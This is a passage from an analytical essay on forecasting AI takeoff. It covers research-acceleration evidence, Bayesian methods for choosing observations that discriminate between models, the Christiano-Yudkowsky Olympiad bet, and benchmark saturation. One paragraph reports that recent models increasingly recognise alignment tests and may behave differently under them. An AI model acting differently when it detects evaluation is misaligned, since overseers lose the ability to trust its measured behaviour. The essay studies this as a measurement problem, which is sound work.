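Davidson's largest update is about a. AI's contribution to research labour seems to have grown a great deal while capability scores rose by about two years' worth of earlier progress. Davidson would have expected that much growth in contribution to require a much larger rise in capability. The update on b is small. Anthropic's pace doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. A limit at several times today's pace is still quite possible. Some new methods may also work only in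 very large training runs, in which case a shortage of chips would limit discoveries however many researchers there were.

Davidson updates a little on c, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 came from causes other than AI. If AI contributed little labour, and neither hiring nor compute for experiments grew unusually fast, then research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which is also evidence for a stronger loop. Davidson is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project and thinks it "could still go either way".

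Cotra calculated the tenfold gain in labour productivity for the first two stages, and compares it to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Ten times as many employees would achieve much less than this speedup, because people in large teams duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

The calculation also implies that just keeping progress at twice its old pace requires more and more help from AI, because finding new ideas gets harder more quickly than before, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. Progress should slow down again if AI's help stops growing. If that help grows fast enough for the acceleration to compound, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

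Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first accepted a large increase in labour productivity but then reconsidered. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep using the best models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this answer implies a labour speedup of about 1.3 and an overall speedup of 1.10 to 1.12.

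The survey works better than asking people how many times faster they work, because it makes them think about a trade. But GPT-5.2 was already useful for research, so the 1.3 figure leaves out whatever help it gave. The answers also come from a different company.

Tadepalli suspects that compute for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. If compute for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Greenblatt gives an overall speedup of 1.24, which is 31% of a doubling on a log scale. That is more than the 20% METR left for everything other than AI, but less than Tadepalli expects, which is a share equal to AI's. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so part of the speedup from compute would be an indirect effect of AI. That speedup would be harder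 to sustain, however, because chips cost money and take time to build.

### What the lack of a jump implied in 2025

The absence of a jump also changed Greenblatt's forecasts in August 2025. At the start of that year, there were good arguments that developers would scale up reinforcement learning and produce a large jump, after which AI might have been able to complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, no such jump had occurred. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

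Progress in 2025 was faster than before. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, though Greenblatt noted that a one-time bump from OpenAI's o3 model followed by the old pace would also fit the data. The probability of early automation still fell because Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was quite plausible, and most of that probability depended on it. A reader asked whether this was too large an update from a single release. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that most of the update came from the rest of the year.

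The update from 25% to 15% lowers the odds by a factor of about 1.9, so it assumes that a year without a large jump was about half as likely if automation was coming early. It also implies how much a jump should have raised the estimate. If the chance of a jump was 30%, the rule that today's probability is the average of tomorrow's gives

0.25 = 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.48

A jump should therefore have raised the chance of automation by 2029 to about 48%. Tadepalli calls people's updates after METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric", but Greenblatt's post clearly shows an update towards later dates when an expected jump did not come. Greenblatt also argues there that full automation before 2028 would mostly require a trend break, which meant taking a later break seriously if one came.

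### Naam's and Erdil's objections

Ramez Naam thinks the faster forecasts start from an inflated measure of what AI can already do. For September 2026, Naam converted the best benchmark scores into a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's estimate for its internal work is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so the benchmark horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. Matching models one to one reduces the gaps to 33-fold and 41-fold. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks needing tasks that a computer can grade, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work.

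A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing its slope. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the benchmark horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If horizons in real work also double every four months, a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or about 20 months, to close. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay, but the evidence for OpenAI covers only June to October.

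The objection is strongest against *AI 2027* and against forecasts that extrapolate the time horizon until it reaches months or years. It applies less directly to the November update. The AI Futures Project had already called the method's weaknesses "huge" in August, partly because nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to automated coding. It had also begun to use measures of how much AI speeds up programmers, though these often depend on employees' self-reports.

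Erdil's objection is about what happens after AI automates its own research. In a software-only singularity, AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, and this feedback loop might produce ten years of progress in six months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

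METR's report is weak evidence on this point because it covers one year in which Anthropic could still buy more chips. It is even weaker evidence on whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon match the best experts in other fields. Tadepalli notes that people who expect a long wait usually dispute this, because AI would need data from those fields that it can't generate itself. A forecaster who shares that view can accept every figure METR published and expect automated AI research years earlier than before, while moving their date for superintelligence much less.

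Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their forecast dates suggest. Erdil still gives a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, and both said that the world needs a plan for it. Raising the probability of a software-only singularity from 15% to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6.

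## How can observations that separate rival takeoff models be fixed in advance?

New evidence can settle a disagreement like the one between Erdil and Kokotajlo only if both agree beforehand which observations would favor each model. Once people know a result, they can usually find a reason to say their preferred model predicted it.

A discriminating observation is a possible result to which rival models give clearly different probabilities before the result is known. To find one, a forecaster lists the models and gives each a starting probability. For each model, someone who understands it then states a probability distribution for a measurable result by a certain date. Unlike "AI progress will accelerate," a forecast such as "There is a 60% chance that Anthropic's index will rise by more than 35 points in 2027" is specific enough for a defender of another model to put a different number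 on the same event.

### How much a question is worth

Some questions are much more useful than others, and a forecaster can calculate how useful before the answer arrives. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* credits the idea to Dennis Lindley, who proposed in 1956 that researchers compare experiments by the information they expect from each. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* applies it to estimating unknown quantities. For two rival models, A and B, a convenient measure is the expected log likelihood ratio:

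D(A, B) = Σ P(x | A) × log₂[P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

The sum runs over every possible result x. D(A, B) is the average number of bits by which the result will favour A over B if A is correct, where one bit doubles the odds. D(B, A) is the average number of bits by which it will favour B over A if B is correct. Neither can be negative, so the evidence favours the correct model on average, though any single result can mislead.

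Suppose model A gives an event a 70% chance and model B gives it 30%. Whether or not the event happens, the odds between the models change by a factor of 2.3, and the expected evidence, D, is 0.49 bits whichever model is correct. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes 4.3 bits, so it would typically require about nine independent questions of this kind. If the probabilities were 90% and 10%, two questions would usually be enough.

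In 1967 George Box and William Hill used Lindley's idea to choose experiments that separate rival models. As *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches* (2018) explains, they looked for the experiment with the largest expected fall in uncertainty about which model is right. That quantity is hard to calculate, so they maximised an upper bound on it. For two models with starting probabilities p and 1 − p, the bound is

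p(1 − p) × [D(A, B) + D(B, A)]

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so an experiment is most useful to someone undecided. Rivals who disagree about p can still agree on D, because D doesn't depend on the starting odds.

An older method chose the experiment where the models' predictions differed most. According to *GPdoemd* (2018), Box and Hill objected that this ignores experimental noise and uncertainty about each model's parameters. A 10-point gap between two forecasts barely helps to tell them apart if each has a margin of error of 30 points. *GPdoemd* also notes that Box and Hill's method ranks the models against each other, so it keeps the least inaccurate one even if all of them are bad. Other methods can reject every model. Takeoff forecasters should therefore also write down in advance which results would make them doubt all the models.

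The data and the analysis must also be fixed in advance. For an AI index, this means specifying the version, which AI models count, whether a model is dated by its completion or its release, and how to fit the trend. The organisers of the earthquake forecasting experiments settled the equivalent choices before the test period began. Finally, the forecaster records the odds that each possible result would produce. If two questions depend on the same underlying event, such as one company's next training run, their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied.

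### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky came close to following this procedure in late 2021, when they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to be built before the contest and reach the gold standard under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability of this below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

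Christiano treated the two probabilities as exact to work out how strongly each result would favour one side. A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by 16 to 8, or one bit. Four years without one would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both reported results at the gold-medal level. An OpenAI researcher, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, described the conditions as two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access, and proofs written in ordinary language. There was still some confusion about the bet's terms, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while the later definition required an AI built before the contest. In comments on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano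 hoped that both the bet and the market would use the stricter definition. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano had also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. These figures imply likelihood ratios of about 2.3 and 2. Since today's probability should equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, four years without a gold medal should have lowered the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%.

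If two people's forecasts for an event differ by a factor of 2, the probabilities implied by their theories of AI don't necessarily differ by the same factor. One commenter thought observers should shift only about 5% of relative weight towards Yudkowsky, because neither forecaster had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed, and wrote that the bet mostly tested intuitions about an unfamiliar field. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had received little investment, so the result was weak evidence about whether well-funded technologies improve smoothly.

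The bet was also a weak test by Lindley's measure. Its expected information, averaged over the two forecasters, was only about 0.045 bits, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would typically take about 95 independent bets like it. Both men thought gold unlikely, and the more probable result, no gold, would have moved the odds by only a tenth. If Yudkowsky had given 80% to some easier result and Christiano 40%, the odds would still have moved 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour if it happened, but 3 to 1 in Christiano's favour if it didn't. The expected information would have been about 0.5 bits, eleven times as much.

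Yudkowsky won the bet, but his forecast was still much too low, and a prediction market would have beaten both him and Christiano. After Christiano published the terms, a trader pushed the market's price down from 58% to 40%. If we take 40% as the market's forecast, the gold medals favoured it over Yudkowsky's by 2.5 to 1 and over Christiano's by 5 to 1, though the market's traders may have had looser terms in mind.

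The medals were weaker evidence of new abilities than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written before the 2025 contest, set out which results would be informative and which would only generate hype. It noted that a specialised Google system had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. After the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that the problems the models solved were of easy to medium difficulty and within reach of earlier systems, so solving them mainly showed better reliability. The one problem they missed was among the three hardest since 2000, and failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. The contest had almost no problems between these two levels of difficulty, where results would have been most informative.

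Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for better questions. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth but could not find a satisfactory way to settle the bet, because on Yudkowsky's view the payment would come due just before everyone died. They found no clear disagreement about an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and that would be resolved early enough to matter.

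### What revenue says about a sudden takeoff

In 2023 Christiano proposed using AI revenue as a continuous test. On the gradual view, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. They should earn less on the sudden view, but nobody had said how much less. He suggested treating every order of magnitude between $10 million and $10 trillion a year as equally likely to be the last one revenue reaches before a sudden takeoff.

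There are six orders of magnitude in that range. If revenue reaches R dollars without a takeoff, the likelihood ratio in favour of the gradual view is

6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

| Annual revenue reached | Ratio for a gradual takeoff |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.2 |
| $1 billion | 1.5 |
| $10 billion | 2 |
| $100 billion | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 6 |

Christiano estimated revenue at about $1 billion for 2023, which gives a ratio of 1.5. Each further tenfold rise in revenue is stronger evidence against the sudden view than the one before, because it rules out a larger share of that view's remaining range. This evidence builds up slowly, whereas the strongest evidence for a sudden takeoff would be the takeoff itself.

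A critic who expects a fast takeoff replied that the fast-takeoff view makes no forecast about AI revenue. Conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium either, but nobody takes that to mean that every half-life from a femtosecond to the age of the universe is equally likely. The critic would forecast AI revenue from other knowledge, such as the size of the markets that AI could enter. Translation alone was worth around $60 billion a year, and software had been doing some of it, badly, since the 1990s. Hardly anyone would have predicted that AI would never earn a billion dollars.

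The critic is right about the low end of the range, because someone who had always given a 90% chance that ordinary AI would pass $100 billion in revenue should update by a factor of only 1.1 when it does. But Christiano is also right that anyone who expects AI to have little effect on the world before a sudden takeoff is making a claim about revenue, even if it applies only above $1 trillion. That person may hold that only revenue at the top of the range should cause an update, but has to say how much revenue. Until then, the ratios in the table compare Christiano's own view with a guess at what the other side believes.

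### Conditional trees

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of conditional trees, a method meant to find informative questions more systematically. An interviewer starts from a distant outcome, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100, and asks an expert which earlier events would most change its probability. Those events become branches. The expert then estimates the probability of each branch and of the final outcome given that branch, and repeats the process for earlier dates.

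The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three forecasters with excellent records, and collected 75 questions. They then asked eight such forecasters how each answer would change their estimate of extinction risk. On average, the tree questions that would resolve by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

The institute measures the value of information, which is how much the answer to a question should change one forecaster's view of the final outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a warning event a 20% chance, and gives a catastrophe a 15% chance if the warning occurs and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. Learning whether the warning occurs would provide about 0.03 bits of information on average, roughly a tenth of what the forecaster would learn from the final outcome.

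It also measures the value of discrimination, which is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. Imagine a worried forecaster and a sceptic:

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of the warning event | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 35% | 11% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 22.5% | 1% |

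The gap is now 28 points. It would fall to 24 points if the warning event happened and to 21.5 if it didn't. A question can be informative for each person and still leave the gap unchanged, if the answer would shift both estimates by the same amount in the same direction.

These measures depend on how well people can forecast their own future opinions. The sceptic might promise to move from 2% to 11% after a warning event, then decide when it happens that it wasn't the event they had meant. Eight forecasters are also too few to give much confidence in a ninefold difference. Still, the method requires people to state the link between a near event and a distant one, which the Olympiad bet lacked until Christiano supplied it.

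### A step or a doubled slope?

The same arithmetic gives the time needed to tell whether a jump has changed the pace of progress. In the earlier example, a single step and a doubled pace explained the 5-point jump equally well, but their predictions then diverge by 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month.

Suppose releases scatter around the true line according to a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the next release lands exactly where the doubled slope predicts. If the two predictions are Δ points apart, the likelihood ratio for the doubled slope is

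exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

With σ = 1.5, the ratio reaches 20 when the gap is 3.7 points, about three months after the jump. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) shows that, for two normal predictions with the same variance, Box and Hill's criterion depends only on the squared gap divided by that variance. Halving σ therefore has the same effect on the criterion as doubling the gap.

If the scatter instead follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale, the ratio is

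(1 + Δ² / 3σ²)²

This reaches 20 at a gap of 4.8 points, after about four months. The next table shows how many months must pass before one release on the doubled slope gives odds of 20 to 1 or 1,000 to 1.

| Scale of the scatter (points) | 20 to 1, normal | 20 to 1, t | 1,000 to 1, normal | 1,000 to 1, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 23 |
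| 6 | 11.7 | 15.5 | 17.8 | 46 |

When the scale is 1.5, heavy-tailed scatter adds only a month to the wait for odds of 20 to 1, but seven months to the wait for 1,000 to 1, because under a t distribution a single release can always land far from the trend by chance. Several releases are therefore much better evidence than one. Two releases on the doubled slope, three and six months after the jump, together give odds of about 830 to 1 even with t scatter.

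These waiting times are for a typical result. If the pace has doubled and the scatter is normal with σ = 1.5, a release after three months has a 50% chance of giving 20 to 1 or better. About one time in nine, it will land closer to the step's prediction and be evidence for the wrong model. A forecaster who wants a 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1 would need to wait almost five months.

The calculation also assumes that the size of the jump is known exactly. If the only evidence is the score of the model that jumped, which has the same scatter as any other score, the spread of each prediction rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points and the wait grows from three months to a little over four.

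Learning whether the rate of rare events has changed takes much longer than any of this. In 2018 Aaron Clauset asked whether the scarcity of very large wars between states since 1945 shows that the world has become more peaceful. He fitted a model with a constant rate of war and an unchanging distribution of war sizes to the record from 1823 to 2003. The model often produced quiet periods like the one after 1945. Clauset found that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

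It takes a long time to tell whether very large wars have stopped. If they begin once every 50 years on average, a period of T years without one has probability e^(−T/50). That period must last about 150 years to favour a world without such wars by 20 to 1. A single peaceful year is therefore very weak evidence, whereas an AI capability index gives a new measurement with every model release.

AI forecasters face both kinds of question. They can learn within months whether the pace has doubled, but not whether very large jumps have become more common. If jumps of a year or more used to happen once every five years, and someone claims they now happen twice as often, it would take 15 years without one to favour the old rate by 20 to 1.

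### Tests that stop measuring

A test becomes poor at distinguishing levels of capability once AI models score near its maximum. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, an improvement in capability that would raise a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 98.2% only to 99.3%. At that point, two takeoff models could predict very different capabilities but almost the same score. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of GPQA, a set of science questions that was extremely hard for AI models in early 2024 and close to solved about a year later.

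METR ran into this problem with its time horizon. It published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with new and harder tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached a horizon of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The models did worse on the update's tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

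A test that every model fails can't measure progress, but the first pass can be very informative. Such a test also covers work that reinforcement learning has improved less, because the results are hard to check automatically. Epoch AI warned in April that the acceleration since 2024 might not extend to such tasks, because the benchmarks with enough history to show a trend mostly covered programming and mathematics.

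Replacing a saturated test can also change what is being measured. METR (2026) acknowledged that changing its tasks in January slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. Cotra's forecasts of the longest horizon at the end of 2026 show how much that can matter. The January forecast had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. In March, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

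The 27 hours measured in November are close to the January median. Suppose both forecasts were roughly log-normal, with the spread implied by the January percentiles, and the March median was 100 hours. A final result of 27 hours would then favour the January forecast by about 12 to 1. But METR measured the 27 hours on different tasks from the ones Cotra had in mind, and the old tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons that long. Without a rule for changing tasks, nobody can say with confidence which forecast did better.

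The method of analysis can change the measured horizon even if the tasks stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at METR's tasks would raise AI horizons by 28–47%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the date on which a model crosses any given horizon would be one to two months earlier. The doubling time barely changed, so a bet on it is safer than a bet on when the horizon will pass 100 hours.

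### Hidden models, gaming and vague forecasts

Public tests also miss models that companies haven't released. A forecaster can include these models only if outsiders such as METR get to measure them, and must decide beforehand whether to date them by completion or release. If the two dates are three months apart, the choice makes a difference of nearly 4 points at the old pace, about the same as the gap that gave odds of 20 to 1 in favor of a doubled pace when the scatter was 1.5 points. Switching between the dates in the middle of a test can therefore create equally strong evidence for a doubled pace even if the pace hasn't changed.

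Some of the best evidence, such as what Anthropic redacted from METR's report, may never become public. Naam wants Anthropic to publish the kind of internal data that OpenAI and Google have started to release. To help test takeoff models, a company would ideally promise to publish a particular number on a particular date, before it knows whether the number will be favorable.

Developers can also aim for a result once they know people are watching it. Suppose that, if underlying progress kept its old pace, there would be a 10% chance that a company would tune its next model until the index showed a doubled pace. A result on the doubled slope then cannot favour a real doubling by more than 10 to 1. The Olympiad bet was well designed for this, since the AI had to exist before the contest and the problems were new.

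Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR's *Notas de investigación*, its list of research notes in Spanish, describes a comparison of 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, with 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often from clues in the test environment. This makes secret tasks and tasks taken from real work more valuable, though it doesn't prove that telling the tests apart changed the models' scores.

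A forecast can also fail because it leaves out the information needed to score it. *AI 2027* included a curve for the time horizon at 80% success. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted that GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. Another user replied that the curve showed four hours by the end of the year, and called the gap strong evidence against the curve. The curve was specific enough to check, but it had no margin of error. Without one, it doesn't give the probability of a miss that large, so the strength of the evidence is a matter of opinion. Mowshowitz later judged METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. Because a scenario can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another, each measure needs its own probabilities.

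*METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, made a more useful prediction. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, and the prediction was that they would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown on average, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year. The forecast can still come true by the end of 2027. If it had given a separate probability for each year, the November estimate would have partly tested it.

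The hardest case is a model that permits any outcome, which many people say is true of the abrupt-jump view before the jump. The forecaster can still give such a model a very wide distribution. Suppose it spreads its probability evenly over 40 index points, while the step and the doubled slope each predict the next release with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1.5 points. A release that lands exactly on one of those two predictions favours it over the wide distribution by about 11 to 1, while a release far from both favours the wide distribution. Someone who won't commit even to a wide distribution has made no forecast that can be tested, and shouldn't claim afterwards to have expected the result.

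### Candidate observations

Several measurements due by the end of 2027 could help separate the four families of takeoff model. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year. Someone who expects gradual acceleration might give a 60% chance that it will rise by more than 35 points in 2027, and someone who expects bottlenecks might give 15%. A rise of more than 35 points would favour gradual acceleration by 4 to 1, and any other result would favour bottlenecks by about 2 to 1.

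OpenAI's pretraining loss is another good candidate, provided OpenAI measures it on the same text as before. A used-up backlog predicts a fall of about 0.02 over six months, while a lasting change of pace predicts about 0.08. A lasting fall in loss could come from better research, more compute or both, so this measurement separates the explanations of 2026 better than it separates the families.

The most direct evidence on the feedback loop would be how much AI speeds up researchers. METR's research notes list a pilot from 30 November 2026 in which each researcher had eight hours of their own active time to make the same training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether AI's help is still growing, without relying on researchers' impressions of their own productivity.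 Because the task is fixed, the experiment would not measure how much AI helps researchers choose what to work on, where bottlenecks may be worst.

The entries below are inferences from the assumptions of each family of models. The defenders of each family would have to replace these inferences with probabilities before the entries could be used as a test.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | Steady trend | Gradual acceleration | Bottlenecks | Late, abrupt jump |
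|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in Anthropic's index | Near the recent 29 points, or lower | Well above 29 and still growing | Above 29 for a time, then level or falling | Near 29 until the jump |
| Speedup of researchers in repeated randomised trials | Small and nearly constant | Larger with each new model | Larger on single tasks, but total research output lags | Small until the jump |
| AI-designed tests that researchers find useful | A slow rise from zero | A steady rise, some time after coding | Still rare | Rare, then suddenly common |
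| Effect of slower growth in compute for experiments | Progress slows in proportion | Progress slows somewhat, but AI's help makes up for part of it | Progress slows sharply | Little effect on when the jump comes |
| AI revenue before AI research is fully automated | Keeps growing at about its earlier rate | Reaches trillions of dollars a year | Grows for many years | May stay far below that |
| Largest lead of one model over the trend | Months | Months | Months | Possibly years |
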